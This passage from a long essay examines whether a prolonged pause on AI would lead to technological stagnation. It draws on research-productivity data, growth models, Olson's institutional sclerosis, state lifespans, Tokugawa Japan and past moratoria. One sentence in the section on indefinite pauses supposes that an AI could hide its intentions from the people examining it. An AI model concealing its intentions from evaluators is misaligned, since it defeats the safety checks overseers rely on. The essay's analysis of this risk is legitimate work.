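Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics had used a worse database. They found that a fifth of the entries they could match in it were not research. These included obituaries, editorials, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* books, none of which would normally cite anything. The database used for the 2023 study contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. Park,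 Leahey and Funk also reran their analysis with the critics' own statistical correction for papers without references. The average disruptiveness score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is nearly the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel prize.

*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, announced that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected, but the published title says only that the errors "can partially drive" it. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, added that it does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, responded that more than 100 other studies had found declining disruptiveness, some without using citations.

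Figures in the reply help explain why the argument is so hard to settle. The average paper in the original data scored 0.040, and 4.3% of papers scored exactly 1. Those papers contribute 0.043 to the average, so the remaining 95.7% must average slightly below zero. Some of the scores of 1 are surely genuine, but an average that depends so heavily on a small group of papers is a fragile measure of science as a whole.

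Reference lists have also grown longer, which gives later authors more chances to cite a paper's sources and lowers its score even if science has not changed. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), by Alexander Petersen and colleagues, demonstrates this effect with mathematics and simulations. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) traces the decline largely to growth in R, but Park and his co-authors report that a version of the index without R declines too. The 2025 paper also finds that papers increasingly combine sources in unusual ways, whereas the 2023 study reported the opposite trend.

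The index probably still declines after these corrections, but by less than it first appeared to. That decline is weak evidence of slower progress, because a discovery can be very useful without making older work obsolete. In the 2023 study, Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62, while a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, now a foundation of computational chemistry, scored −0.22. The work in both papers led to Nobel prizes. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a study by Jens Newig and colleagues, according to which a high score in social science may reflect little more than relabelled ideas and missing citations. The 2023 study also found that the number of highly disruptive papers each year had stayed roughly constant. Their share fell because scientists published so many more papers of other kinds.

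### A 500-fold decline since 1800

MacAskill extended the calculation back to the start of the nineteenth century. Productivity in England grew by about 1.7% a year between 1810 and 1870, when England was at the technological frontier. Growth at the frontier since then has been similar or a little slower. Research productivity must therefore have fallen by about as much as research effort has risen.

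Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated the growth in research effort since 1800 for William MacAskill in two ways. The first assumes that effort grew by 3% a year in the nineteenth century and 4% in the twentieth, which gives about a thousandfold increase. The second multiplies the growth in the population that could contribute to frontier research by the growth in the share of that population doing research. The population rose at least 15-fold, from the 190 million people of Europe in 1800 to the 3.6 billion who now live in countries of at least upper-middle income, and the share rose perhaps 30-fold. The product is 450, or 570 with the exact population figures, and MacAskill's What We Owe The Future uses "at least 500x".

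The nineteenth-century figures are guesses from a few case studies, but even if the true increase were only 100-fold, research productivity would have fallen by 99%.

The calculation also gives a second estimate of β. Growth of 1.7% a year over 220 years multiplies technology by about 40, and a 500-fold fall in research productivity over the same period implies a β of about 1.7. MacAskill uses 2, because total factor productivity leaves out the extra machines and buildings that better technology makes worthwhile. With a β of 2, each doubling of technology requires four times as much research, compared with eight times as much under Bloom's figure.

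The forecaster Eli Lifland accepts that research effort has grown at least 500-fold, but thinks the statistics may understate progress. Many of the most talented people now write software, and much of their work is free to use. GDP counts a web search only through the advertising sold with it. Lifland expects that many highly productive people would rather give up half their salary than the internet. He thinks the true rate of progress may have risen 5- to 50-fold, in which case research productivity would have fallen only 10- to 100-fold.

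MacAskill answers that mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if measurement has become worse. Economists who tried to add the value of free services found that it explained a small part of the recent slowdown. Older statistics also missed a great deal, such as the value of running water, electric light and the telephone. Lifland replies that the internet has probably done more for research than the telephone did. That is plausible, but his range is much less so, at least as a claim about benefits people already enjoy. Progress five times faster than 1.7% a year would have made people about five times better off every twenty years, and progress fifty times faster would have made them about 200,000 times better off.

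He could avoid that implication with his next objection, that research takes a long time to produce growth. Growth today may come from the smaller number of researchers who were working twenty years ago. But a constant delay would have affected the figures for 1800 too, leaving the trend almost unchanged, so the delay would have to have grown. If it had lengthened by twenty years, during which research effort typically doubles, the fall since 1800 would be about 230-fold instead of 500-fold.

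Lifland also argues that new paradigms make new easy discoveries possible. After the GPT-3 language model appeared in 2020, researchers quickly found that models reason better when prompted to work step by step, and corrected earlier estimates of how much data the models need. Similarly, Bloom and his co-authors found that productivity in cancer research rose for about a decade before it fell. Park, Leahey and Funk cite studies that find research becoming more disruptive in young fields such as AI and fetal surgery.

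This is a good reason not to extrapolate from one mature industry. It is a weaker objection to the figures for the whole economy, which already include electronics, antibiotics, computing and every other new field of the past century. To reverse the trend, new fields would have to open up faster than before or be richer in easy discoveries. Lifland later accepted that research productivity has fallen and now disputes only by how much, which leads him to expect a more gradual slowdown.

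### When lower productivity leads to stagnation

Total progress is research productivity multiplied by research effort. Productivity has fallen a long way, but effort has risen almost as fast, and the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year for two centuries. *Draft for comment*, an essay on whether ideas becoming harder to find implies stagnation, argues that readers outside economics have misinterpreted Bloom's paper on this point. The paper's evidence comes from a period of sustained growth, and it shows that maintaining this growth has required more and more research effort.

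Stagnation follows only if research effort stops growing, and even then it arrives slowly. If effort stays constant from now on and technology currently grows at a rate g₀, the growth rate after t years is

g₀/(1 + βg₀t).

With MacAskill's β of 2 and initial growth of 2% a year, the growth rate halves after 25 years and falls to 0.1% after 475 years, compared with about 300 years in the earlier example of a constant population.

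Research effort cannot grow at its past rate for long without more people. The United States spent 3.1% of its GDP on research and development (R&D) in 2019. Firms report that R&D makes up only about 55% of their spending on innovation, so the share of GDP spent on innovation may be nearer 6%. If the workforce stopped growing and research effort kept rising by 4% a year, that share would double every 18 years and reach about 45% after 53 years, and there would be too few people for all other work long before then.

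Poorer countries can supply many more researchers, which would postpone the limit, but a falling world population would bring it closer. AI systems have begun to produce research results of their own and could remove the limit. If they don't, growth at today's rate seems unlikely to last much more than a century, with or without a deliberate delay.

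## Do institutions grow rigid with age, and would a long ban make them more so?

Part of the slowdown in growth may come from regulation and market structure, as Fort and her co-authors pointed out, and people could in principle reform those while they wait. The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to doubt that they would. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that stable societies develop institutional sclerosis, gradually losing the ability to change as interest groups, rules and vetoes accumulate. A ban lasting centuries would need that kind of stability.

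### How interest groups accumulate

Olson observes that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a tariff raises the price of steel, every steelmaker gains, even those that didn't pay for the lobbying, so each would rather let the others pay. If there are only five steelmakers, they can see who is shirking, and the largest may gain enough to fund the whole campaign alone. The millions of people who buy things made of steel can't watch each other, and each has only a few dollars at stake. Heckelman's *Explaining the rain* describes how large groups sometimes get round this by offering members something outsiders can't have, such as cheap insurance, or by shunning people who refuse to join, though such arrangements take years to build.

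The groups that do form have little reason to pursue economic growth. Suppose a group's members earn 1% of national income, and for $1 million they could lobby successfully for a reform that makes the country $50 million richer. Their share of the gain would be $500,000, so they would lose money. For the same $1 million they might instead obtain a tariff that brings them $10 million and costs the country $100 million. After paying for the lobbying and bearing their $1 million share of the tariff's cost, they would come out $8 million ahead. A group that included most of the country would bear most of that cost and would have a reason not to seek such a tariff.

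In a stable society, new interest groups keep forming and old ones rarely disband. They divert money and talent from invention to fighting over how existing wealth is divided. They also defend the rules their members depend on, so the society is slower to adopt new machines and move workers into new industries. Olson therefore predicted that growth would decline as a stable society aged. It would recover after an upheaval that destroyed the groups, provided that calm followed, because constant upheaval also creates opportunities to take wealth from others. His best-known examples were West Germany and Japan, which grew quickly after defeat in the Second World War broke up their interest groups, while Britain kept its groups and grew slowly.

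### What the statistical tests found

The post-war comparison is weak evidence, because a country with ruined factories and skilled workers can grow fast just by rebuilding. Olson also compared American states. He counted the age of the southern states from the end of the Civil War, because he thought Reconstruction had remade their institutions, and found that older states had more union members and slower income growth. Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, found support for his theory among the rich countries of the OECD, after controlling for several other influences on growth.

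In 1988, Oates and Wallis's *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* repeated the American test with data from the whole twentieth century. It found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly, other things being equal. Younger states also tended to have larger governments, though Olson's theory might lead one to expect smaller ones. Only one version of the analysis supported Olson, and it assumed that interest groups caused all migration between states. That assumption is hard to accept because people also move for warm weather and cheap land, and Oates and Wallis saw no easy way to separate the causes.

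Heckelman reviewed 25 years of such work and judged that, on the whole, both the regressions and the studies of individual countries supported Olson. But Hager (2020) combined the published tests in a meta-analysis, *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, and found that their results diverged. Hager suggested that the theory is too broad and complex for econometric methods to capture.

The important claim for a civilization planning a long delay is that organised groups keep accumulating for as long as stability lasts. Heckelman found only a handful of studies that tested this directly. Examples of such groups blocking changes that would hurt them are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the blockage gets worse over centuries, because hardly any industrial economy has been stable for long enough.

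### Cardwell's Law and the value of rivals

Donald Cardwell, a historian of technology, observed in 1972 that no nation had been very creative for more than a historically short period. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and 2025 Nobel laureate, named this Cardwell's Law and gave it a political explanation in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). A new technique makes somebody's skills or equipment worthless. If those people can't compete in the market, they turn to a guild, a court or the government to block the technique. After the Nuremberg coppersmith Hans Spaichl invented an improved lathe, for example, the city council suppressed it in the 1560s, apparently to please the guild of metal turners. Britain's government took the other side in the 1810s and sent troops against the Luddites, textile workers who were smashing machines. Mokyr thinks a society stays creative only as long as such opponents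 are defeated, and that they eventually succeed in blocking new techniques.

However, they win in only one society at a time. If one state bans a machine, its neighbour can adopt it and grow richer, and the first state must then follow or fall behind. Inventors and explorers can also look for backers in other states, as Columbus did when Portugal turned him down and Castile paid for his voyage. Mokyr argues that this is why Europe as a whole could remain creative even though no single part of it did.

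A made-up example shows how much rivals can help. Suppose any society is open to new technology a fifth of the time. If the world contains only one society, progress stops 80% of the time. If it contains ten that open and close independently, all ten are closed at once only 0.8^10 of the time, or about 11%. The gain depends entirely on their independence, because ten states under the same ban will all be closed to that technology at the same time.

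Mokyr does not think that rivalry between states is enough. *A Culture of Growth* (2016) adds that Europe's scholars wrote to each other across borders, so a book banned in one country could be published in another and find readers across Europe. India was also divided among competing states for long periods, but had no industrial revolution. Cardwell's Law is a generalisation from a few leading nations, some of which lost their lead only because others caught up. Britain, for example, kept inventing after Germany and the United States overtook it. The historical record gives good reason to expect that any one society will turn against new technology at some point, but it doesn't show that the society will stay that way.

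### Did premodern states become more fragile with age?

A society might also become more fragile as it ages. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, tested this with survival analysis, which biologists use to study death and engineers to study mechanical failure. If age makes no difference, a state that reaches its hundredth year is as likely to end in that year as it was in its tenth. If states become more fragile with age, fewer end young than a constant risk would imply.

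The study used two collections of data, which Luke Kemp, who co-wrote it, describes in BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). He and his colleagues compiled a list of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and they also used 291 from Seshat, a historical databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. Because historians dispute many of the dates, they ran the analysis with both early and late estimates. In both collections, a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed high. The pattern held when they left out dynasties, which often fall because of succession quarrels. A person's risk of dying rises much more steeply with age. It doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so hardly anyone lives past 100, whereas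 a few states have lasted far longer than the typical one.

Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) found no ageing in 168 empires. They lasted 298 years on average, and the distribution of their lifetimes closely matched what a constant risk of collapse would produce. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 41 ancient empires reached the same conclusion. Ciliberti acknowledges that a good match doesn't prove the risk was constant, and his test fitted the curve to the average of the same data, which makes a match easier to obtain. He also counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Scheffer and his co-authors have the larger sample, which slightly favours ageing, but their two collections presumably share many states, so neither independently confirms the other.

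Even if ageing is real, the end of a state can be a minor event. Kemp says it may mean only that a warlord replaced the ruling elite. In Mycenaean Greece, however, it meant the lasting loss of government and writing. Many premodern states were so predatory that their subjects may have been better off afterwards. The study therefore measures political turnover, which can happen without loss of technology. It also did not test why the risk rises. Scheffer and his colleagues list environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes.

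These causes may not apply to modern states. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reproduces a lifespan of around 200 years in a simulation, but the mechanism is specific to farming societies. In the simulation, population growth uses up the positions available to the elite. That pressure should be weaker where population is falling and the economy creates new kinds of work.

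Direct evidence on modern states, unlike the premodern record, suggests that older states are more stable. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* compares countries between 1919 and 2015 and finds that those more than 200 years old had less than a thirtieth of the unrest of those under nine years old. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the index divides unrest by population and many old states are large. A riot in a country of one million people counts a hundred times as much as one in a country of 100 million. Old states are also often rich, which may explain some of their stability. *Cliophysics*, a study of political stability in Africa, reports that in some countries the risk of regime change fell after the early years and later rose again, while other countries showed different patterns. These findings don't rule out ageing in modern states, but the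 premodern record is not a safe basis for inferring that they last only about two centuries.

The lifetimes still help us estimate how long an institution enforcing a ban might last. At the constant risk implied by Ciliberti's average, it would have a 71% chance of surviving for a century, a 37% chance of surviving for three centuries and a 3.5% chance of surviving for a thousand years. No empire in his data lasted anywhere near the 10,000 years that MacAskill has proposed for the long reflection. On this record, a ban is much more likely to collapse than to last forever. A world government would have the advantage that no neighbour could conquer it. Conquest ended 70% of the states in the simulation of farming societies, but the largest empires, which had few rivals able to invade them, all fell to internal crises.

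### Hanson's case against halting irreversible change

Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that a general halt to irreversible change would itself transform society, perhaps permanently. He begins by noting that irreversible change is ordinary. People make many small choices about where to live, what to build and whom to imitate, and these choices influence one another. Within a few decades they add up to changes that would be enormously difficult to undo. The car and the contraceptive pill changed society in this way, and no authority decided on the result.

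Stopping such changes for centuries would require control over a vast number of everyday decisions. Preventing nuclear war or watching for asteroids requires coordination on only a few exceptional dangers. Hanson thinks a halt would need something far stronger and more intrusive, which would deserve the name "world government". People would grow up in a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to regard it as proper or even ideal. If ending the halt required a strong consensus, a small group that liked it could keep it in place. Hanson sees "a very real possibility that this regime could continue forever".

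Defenders of a halt can reply that it need only forbid steps that nobody could reverse even in principle, leaving cities, customs and most technologies free to change. Hanson has answered that almost anything short of extinction is reversible if cost doesn't matter, so the rule has to set a cost above which a step counts as irreversible. He is right, but that cost can be set very high. A halt that covered only interstellar settlement and a few other steps would need much less control than the one he attacks, though it would also protect people from fewer mistakes.

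Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives a different reason why the halt might never end. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Stocker doubts that all good values are compatible. Classical and Christian ideals have coexisted in Europe for two thousand years without merging, and if some such conflicts are permanent, the consensus that is supposed to end the reflection will never come. The people reflecting would also be shaped by their own society. Philosophers raised under a halt might defend it, as Aristotle, who lived among slaves, defended slavery.

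Stocker also worries that groups would break the halt before their rivals could, while Hanson fears that it would last too long. They could both be right if the outcome depends on enforcement. A weakly enforced halt would fail as Stocker describes. Preventing that would take a regime powerful enough to suppress its opponents, and such a regime could also suppress people who thought the reflection had gone on long enough.

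### Would people reason worse without competition?

Another objection, raised in 2022 by the pseudonymous essayist Larks, is that a halt might damage the thinking it was meant to make time for. Hunters who misjudge their prey go hungry, and firms that misjudge their customers lose money. Engineering and trade also train people to follow an argument and to accept unwelcome results. War, though cruel, has punished rulers who lost touch with reality. A world without war, growth or expansion would lose most of these checks on false beliefs.

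Ideas would still compete for believers. Some spread because they are true or useful, and others because they are fun to believe, signal loyalty or justify a claim on other people's money. Larks expects that without practical tests the second kind would spread more than it does now. Larks says, for example, that political fashions have taken hold more firmly in universities than in businesses because a mistaken belief does a university no obvious harm. A halt to growth would make this worse, since a person could then become richer only at someone else's expense. People would put more effort into arguing, often in moral terms, that they deserved a larger share.

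Migration might provide a replacement test, because people tend to leave bad societies for better ones. Larks replies that a society could look attractive while living off its neighbours. MacAskill has also suggested that international rules might have to prevent any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. A popular country would then have to turn migrants away, and migration figures would no longer reflect where people wanted to live.

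The argument rests on analogies and overstates how reliably competition rewards truth. A firm can profit from a false belief that its customers enjoy, and governments at war often mislead the public. Mathematicians have made progress for centuries with little help from markets. Larks also concedes that the long reflection might permit economic growth, which would preserve most of the ordinary checks. A ban on one technology would leave nearly all of them in place. The objection is strongest against a static world economy. Neither Ord nor MacAskill asked for one, but a long enough halt could produce it by accident.

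### How a temporary pause on AI could become indefinite

Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, described in 2023 three ways a pause on AI could become indefinite. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, as many have done with human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary ban. Or they could permit AI in principle but make the rules so strict that nobody could comply, which he compares to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

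He expects the pause to be extended by default. If developers must prove that a system is safe, they may fail for decades, because an AI could be hiding its intentions from the people examining it. Meanwhile computers would keep improving, so lifting the pause would allow a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The longer the pause lasted, the larger that jump would be, and the stronger the case for extending the pause again.

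Olson's theory adds a motive that Barnett mentions only briefly. A pause would protect workers whose jobs AI would otherwise take, and it would employ inspectors and lawyers. Most people who would gain from AI's medicines or cheaper services would not know it. Olson expects rules to outlive their purpose under these conditions. But AI differs from his usual cases because the losers from a pause would include a few very rich companies, which could organise as easily as the steelmakers.

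Enforcement would also get harder. Barnett supposes that an international ban raises the price of computer hardware by 1,000%, to eleven times its former level. Since the price of computing has halved every two to three years, progress in hardware would cancel the increase within about a decade. If better algorithms also halved the required computing every nine months (one estimate for image recognition), the two trends together would cancel it in about two years. A serious ban would slow both trends, but slowing progress in algorithms would mean policing what researchers write and share. Barnett concludes, with some uncertainty, that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

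One objection is that governments and voters would sooner give up the pause than accept a police state. That seems right, so Barnett's two fears partly offset each other. If a ban on AI is that hard to keep, most attempts at an indefinite ban will fail early. Barnett himself doesn't find a permanent ban particularly plausible. His argument is more worrying for delays of ten to thirty years, which a determined group of governments might manage without a police state, and which could easily outlast their original justification.

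### Two centuries of restriction in Tokugawa Japan

Critics of deferral often point to Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. In the 1630s the shogunate banned Japanese people from going abroad, with death as the penalty for those who returned, and expelled the Portuguese. The only Europeans who could still trade were the Dutch, whom it confined to a small island at Nagasaki. In 1721 it issued a law against novelties that banned craftsmen from making new kinds of goods. The shoguns wanted to keep out Christianity and to stop regional lords from growing rich and well armed through trade. They were not waiting for any condition to be met, so they planned no end to the policy, which lasted more than two hundred years.

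Japan did stagnate on some measures. Its population grew from very roughly 17 million in 1600 to 31 million in 1721, but was still only about 32 million in 1846. The economic historians Jean-Pascal Bassino, Stephen Broadberry and their colleagues estimate that output per person rose by an average of only 0.08% a year between 730 and 1874. But that growth came in two periods, from 1450 to 1600 and again after 1721. Income per person was therefore flat in the first century of Tokugawa rule and started to rise at about the time the shogunate banned novelties, though more slowly than in Britain.

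Japan was also less closed than its reputation suggests. The historian Ronald Toby has shown that the shogunate kept up active relations with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands, and Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki throughout. From 1720 the government admitted Western books on subjects other than religion, and doctors used them to learn anatomy. Osaka had an organised market in rice futures by 1730. By the 1860s perhaps 40% of boys and 10% of girls had some schooling. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia, about forty years before surgeons in Boston demonstrated ether, which counts against Larks's doubt that isolated Japan produced any great advance. But Hanaoka swore his students to secrecy, and the method had almost no influence abroad.

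Japan's guns are the most relevant example for anyone who hopes to hold back a weapon. Japan used firearms on a huge scale in the sixteenth century, then kept them but nearly stopped improving them. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) described this period as a return to the sword, but later historians have corrected much of that account. David Howell found that peasants owned many guns and used them to drive off wild boar, and the lords kept arsenals. But with no wars to fight, nobody had much reason to pay for a better gun, and when an American squadron arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal defences were no match for it.

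The squadron's commander, Commodore Matthew Perry, demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate gave way the next year, which ended the policy, and fell within fifteen years. Japan then industrialised quickly, so two centuries of restriction had not destroyed its ability to change. Pressure for change also came from within Japan. By 1850 Saga, one of some 260 semi-independent domains, had used a Dutch manual to build a furnace for casting iron cannon, and other domains later led the revolt that overthrew the shogun.

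Tokugawa Japan kept learning under heavy restrictions and recovered quickly afterward, which makes it a more hopeful model of deferral than critics suggest. It is also bleaker than they suggest in one respect, because Japan depended on an outside rival, represented by Perry, to end the restrictions, and a worldwide ban would leave no outside rival. The best substitute would be something like Japan's domains, partners in the ban that remained independent enough to challenge it.

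### Can people design a ban that ends?

Ord answers the fear of world government by saying he doesn't want one. In *The Precipice*, he warns that it could increase existential risk through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. He would prefer "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop one or two countries endangering everyone. This is a good reply for nuclear weapons, and it might work for interstellar settlement, since few organisations could attempt that and others would see them preparing. It works less well for another of Ord's examples, the genetic improvement of human biology, because small clinics anywhere could do that, so forbidding it for centuries would take much more than minimal control.

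The history of moratoria is more encouraging than Barnett's account of the three routes. He lists several himself that ended quickly.

| Moratorium | Began | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) | 1974 | Scientists agreed in 1975 to resume most of them under safety rules |
| US funding for experiments that could make some viruses more dangerous | 2014 | The government lifted the pause in 2017 |
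| Nuclear tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a 1963 treaty then banned all but underground tests |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | 2011 | The government planned a three-month shutdown, but they never restarted |

The two moratoria that ended in an orderly way covered a narrow subject and had a practical condition for resuming, and the scientists affected wanted to go back to work. The German shutdown became permanent, but Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the moratorium revived an existing policy more than it created one. A moratorium is more likely to end if the technology has large benefits, whether or not ending it is wise. A pause on AI is therefore more likely to end than a ban on human cloning, which few people are impatient to lift.

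An expiry date can help, but the voting rule matters more. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to suspend commercial whaling from 1986 and to review the decision by 1990. The whaling countries have never obtained the three-quarters majority needed to restore catch limits, so the moratorium is still in force. Many people are glad of that, but the mechanism is the one Hanson fears, because it lets a minority keep a temporary measure in place.

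Suppose ten blocs of countries review a ban every ten years, and each has an 80% chance of wanting to end it. If any one bloc can veto ending the ban, the chance that it ends at a given review is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the average wait is more than ninety years. The wait would be longer if the same blocs objected every time, which is likely. If the ban instead lapsed unless all ten blocs renewed it, it would almost certainly end at the first review.

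The second rule could end the ban while the technology is still unsafe. Even if each bloc then had an 80% chance of wanting to renew, the ban would have only an 11% chance of surviving the review, because any one bloc could end it. If renewal required only a simple majority, no single bloc could end the ban, but a government could still leave the agreement, as Japan left the whaling commission in 2019.

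## If only AI is held back, does the rest of technology stall?

A ban on AI would leave people free to design bridges, breed crops and test vaccines, so other technology would not stall immediately. The argument that it would eventually stall depends on the shrinking supply of human researchers. AI is the most likely replacement for them, so a civilization that defers AI gives up its main way out of stagnation.

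This problem is more serious if Hanson is right that only 60 to 90 years' worth of innovation remains. By the time a long ban is lifted, there may be too few researchers left to finish building AI, in which case people who meant only to postpone the technology would have lost it.

### Adding machines to the formula

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, count AI's work as part of the world's research effort. In Jones's formula, that means replacing the human researchers N with N + M, where M is the number of machines that can each do a researcher's whole job. The growth rate of technology becomes

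α(N + M)^λ A^(−β).

Suppose the number of human researchers shrinks while the number of machines grows at rate m. Machines eventually do nearly all the research, so research effort also grows at m. For technology to grow at a steady rate g, the rise in effort must offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which requires λm = βg. Long-run growth is therefore λm/β, which is above zero for any positive m, even if the human population shrinks toward zero.

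The table shows the level of technology as a multiple of today's. It uses the earlier example, in which β = 3, λ = 1, technology initially grows by 1% a year, and the number of human researchers shrinks by 1% a year.

| Years from now | No machine researchers | A fixed number, equal to 25% of today's human researchers | A number that starts at 1% of today's human researchers and grows 3% a year |
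|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| 200 | 1.53 | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| 500 | 1.58 | 1.98 | 32 |

In the last column, total research effort falls by about 45% over the first 88 years because there are still too few machines to make up for the loss of people. It then rises without limit, and technology's growth rate approaches 1% a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster progress. They say human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once the two are similar in size, they expect a century's worth of progress in less than a decade. In the example, a century of progress in ten years would take ten times today's research effort at the start and about 200 times at the end, because by then technology would have risen 2.7-fold and ideas would be twenty times harder to find.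 The number of human scientists could not plausibly grow enough to supply that.

### What AI's research in 2026 shows

AI already does some research work, most visibly in software. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on a two-hour coding exam from its developer, Anthropic.

AI companies also use their models to improve the next ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that his company and others had used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to make the calculations on their chips more efficient. He added that AI could not yet build its own successor without people, but might soon be able to. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage.

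These examples show that AI can take over skilled parts of software research, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of technology. A program can run as soon as it is written, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but nobody can check a cancer drug that way. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in fields such as drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

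Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four in the laboratory and eight in trials on patients. If AI eliminated the laboratory work, the drug would still take eight years, only a third less. Companies could test many more drugs at the same time, but they would need more patients, nurses and doctors, and a shrinking population would have fewer of all three.

### The steps that still need people

Jones calls the tasks that machines can't yet do "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones also gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

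Suppose people must do a share h of the work on every project, the weak links, and machines do the rest instantly. Each project then takes h times as long as before, so N people get through as much research as N/h used to. If h is a quarter, research goes four times as fast. But research still slows in proportion to any fall in the number of people, unless h falls too. To keep technology growing at 1% a year, h would have to fall by 4% a year, matching the 4% annual improvement that better institutions would otherwise have had to supply. If h started at one half, it would have to be below 1% within a century.

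Jones and Tonetti (2026) modeled an economy with weak links and ran three scenarios. If machines eventually take over every task, income becomes infinite in about two centuries. That is impossible in a real economy, but it shows how strongly progress speeds up further progress in the model. If some tasks stay human for good, growth eventually slows. In the baseline, the human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear. Explosive growth takes decades to arrive in every scenario. Jones also considers a more pessimistic possibility, that AI will turn out like electricity and the computer, which kept American growth at 2% without raising it.

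Partial automation might even do harm beyond some point. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI at first helps researchers combine ideas from distant fields. Once AI does about 80% of the tasks, researchers go back to combining ideas close to what they already know, and still more automation slows the growth of knowledge. The 80% figure depends on the numbers chosen for the simulation, so the result is best read as a warning that more research by AI may not bring more progress.

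A short ban does little harm if AI takes decades to change the economy anyway. The same lag is a serious problem for a long ban, because the decades of adjustment begin only when the ban ends. If a ban ended in 2080 and AI then took fifty years to spread through science and industry, AI replacements for human researchers would arrive around 2130, well after the population peak in every forecast.

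Hanson's fear that AI might never arrive looks less well founded now than when he wrote. Overcoming Bias described reaching human-level AI before the deadline as "quite a challenge". If Amodei is right that AI may soon be able to build its own successor, the remaining work is small compared with sixty years' worth of innovation, and a later generation would start from models that already work. But that generation would also need factories to make the chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and a shrinking economy that had not made such chips for a century might struggle to start again.

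### Is a future without advanced AI one of perpetual stagnation?

Some longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future, make the bolder claim that technology would stagnate forever without advanced AI. One of them argued in 2025 that humanity would then live on Earth for another 100,000 years at roughly today's standard of living, until an asteroid or a supervolcano ended it. On this view, protecting the planet, ending scarcity and reaching other stars are problems too large and complex for people to solve unaided. The loss would be similar in scale to extinction, because humanity would miss out on nearly everything it could have achieved.

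The scenario is hard to reconcile with the best reason for expecting stagnation, which is population decline. A population that shrank by 1% a year would fall from eight billion to one person in about 2,300 years. Anyone who expects humanity to last 100,000 years must therefore assume that the decline stops, and if it stops, people can keep doing research. Even if the population settled at a tenth of today's, technology in Jones's example would rise almost sevenfold over that time, although progress would be far too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime and almost any century could be called stagnant.

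Some of the problems on the list are also within reach already. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, without using any AI that a ban would cover. The claim is more convincing for supervolcanoes, which are a harder problem, and for probes sent to other stars, which would have to operate for years without instructions. It is a good argument that some achievements would be much less likely without advanced AI, but it doesn't establish that everything else would stop.

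### Existing AI and narrow scientific tools

People could keep using existing AI while holding back better AI. If existing systems could do as much research as a quarter of today's scientists, and their number stayed fixed, technology in the example would have no upper limit. But its growth would still fall below a tenth of a percent a year after about 160 years, compared with about 120 without them. Existing systems would be a much better way out of stagnation if people kept building computers to run more copies of them. M would then grow even if no model ever improved, though only for research that the models can do without people.

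Narrow tools are easier to defend as safe. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, has saved biologists years of laboratory work. Such tools help human researchers, so they multiply N in the formula, whereas machines that can run a project alone add to it. The difference is small while there are millions of scientists, but it becomes decisive if their number keeps falling, because even a tenfold boost to very few scientists produces little research. A steady supply of new tools could postpone stagnation for a long time, but the gain from each would shrink as the population fell.

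### Genetic enhancement

Eli Lifland says that human cloning and genetic enhancement are already feasible or close to it, and that taboos are the main obstacle. He thinks some countries would experiment with them if stagnation began to look likely, because a country that succeeded might become a world power.

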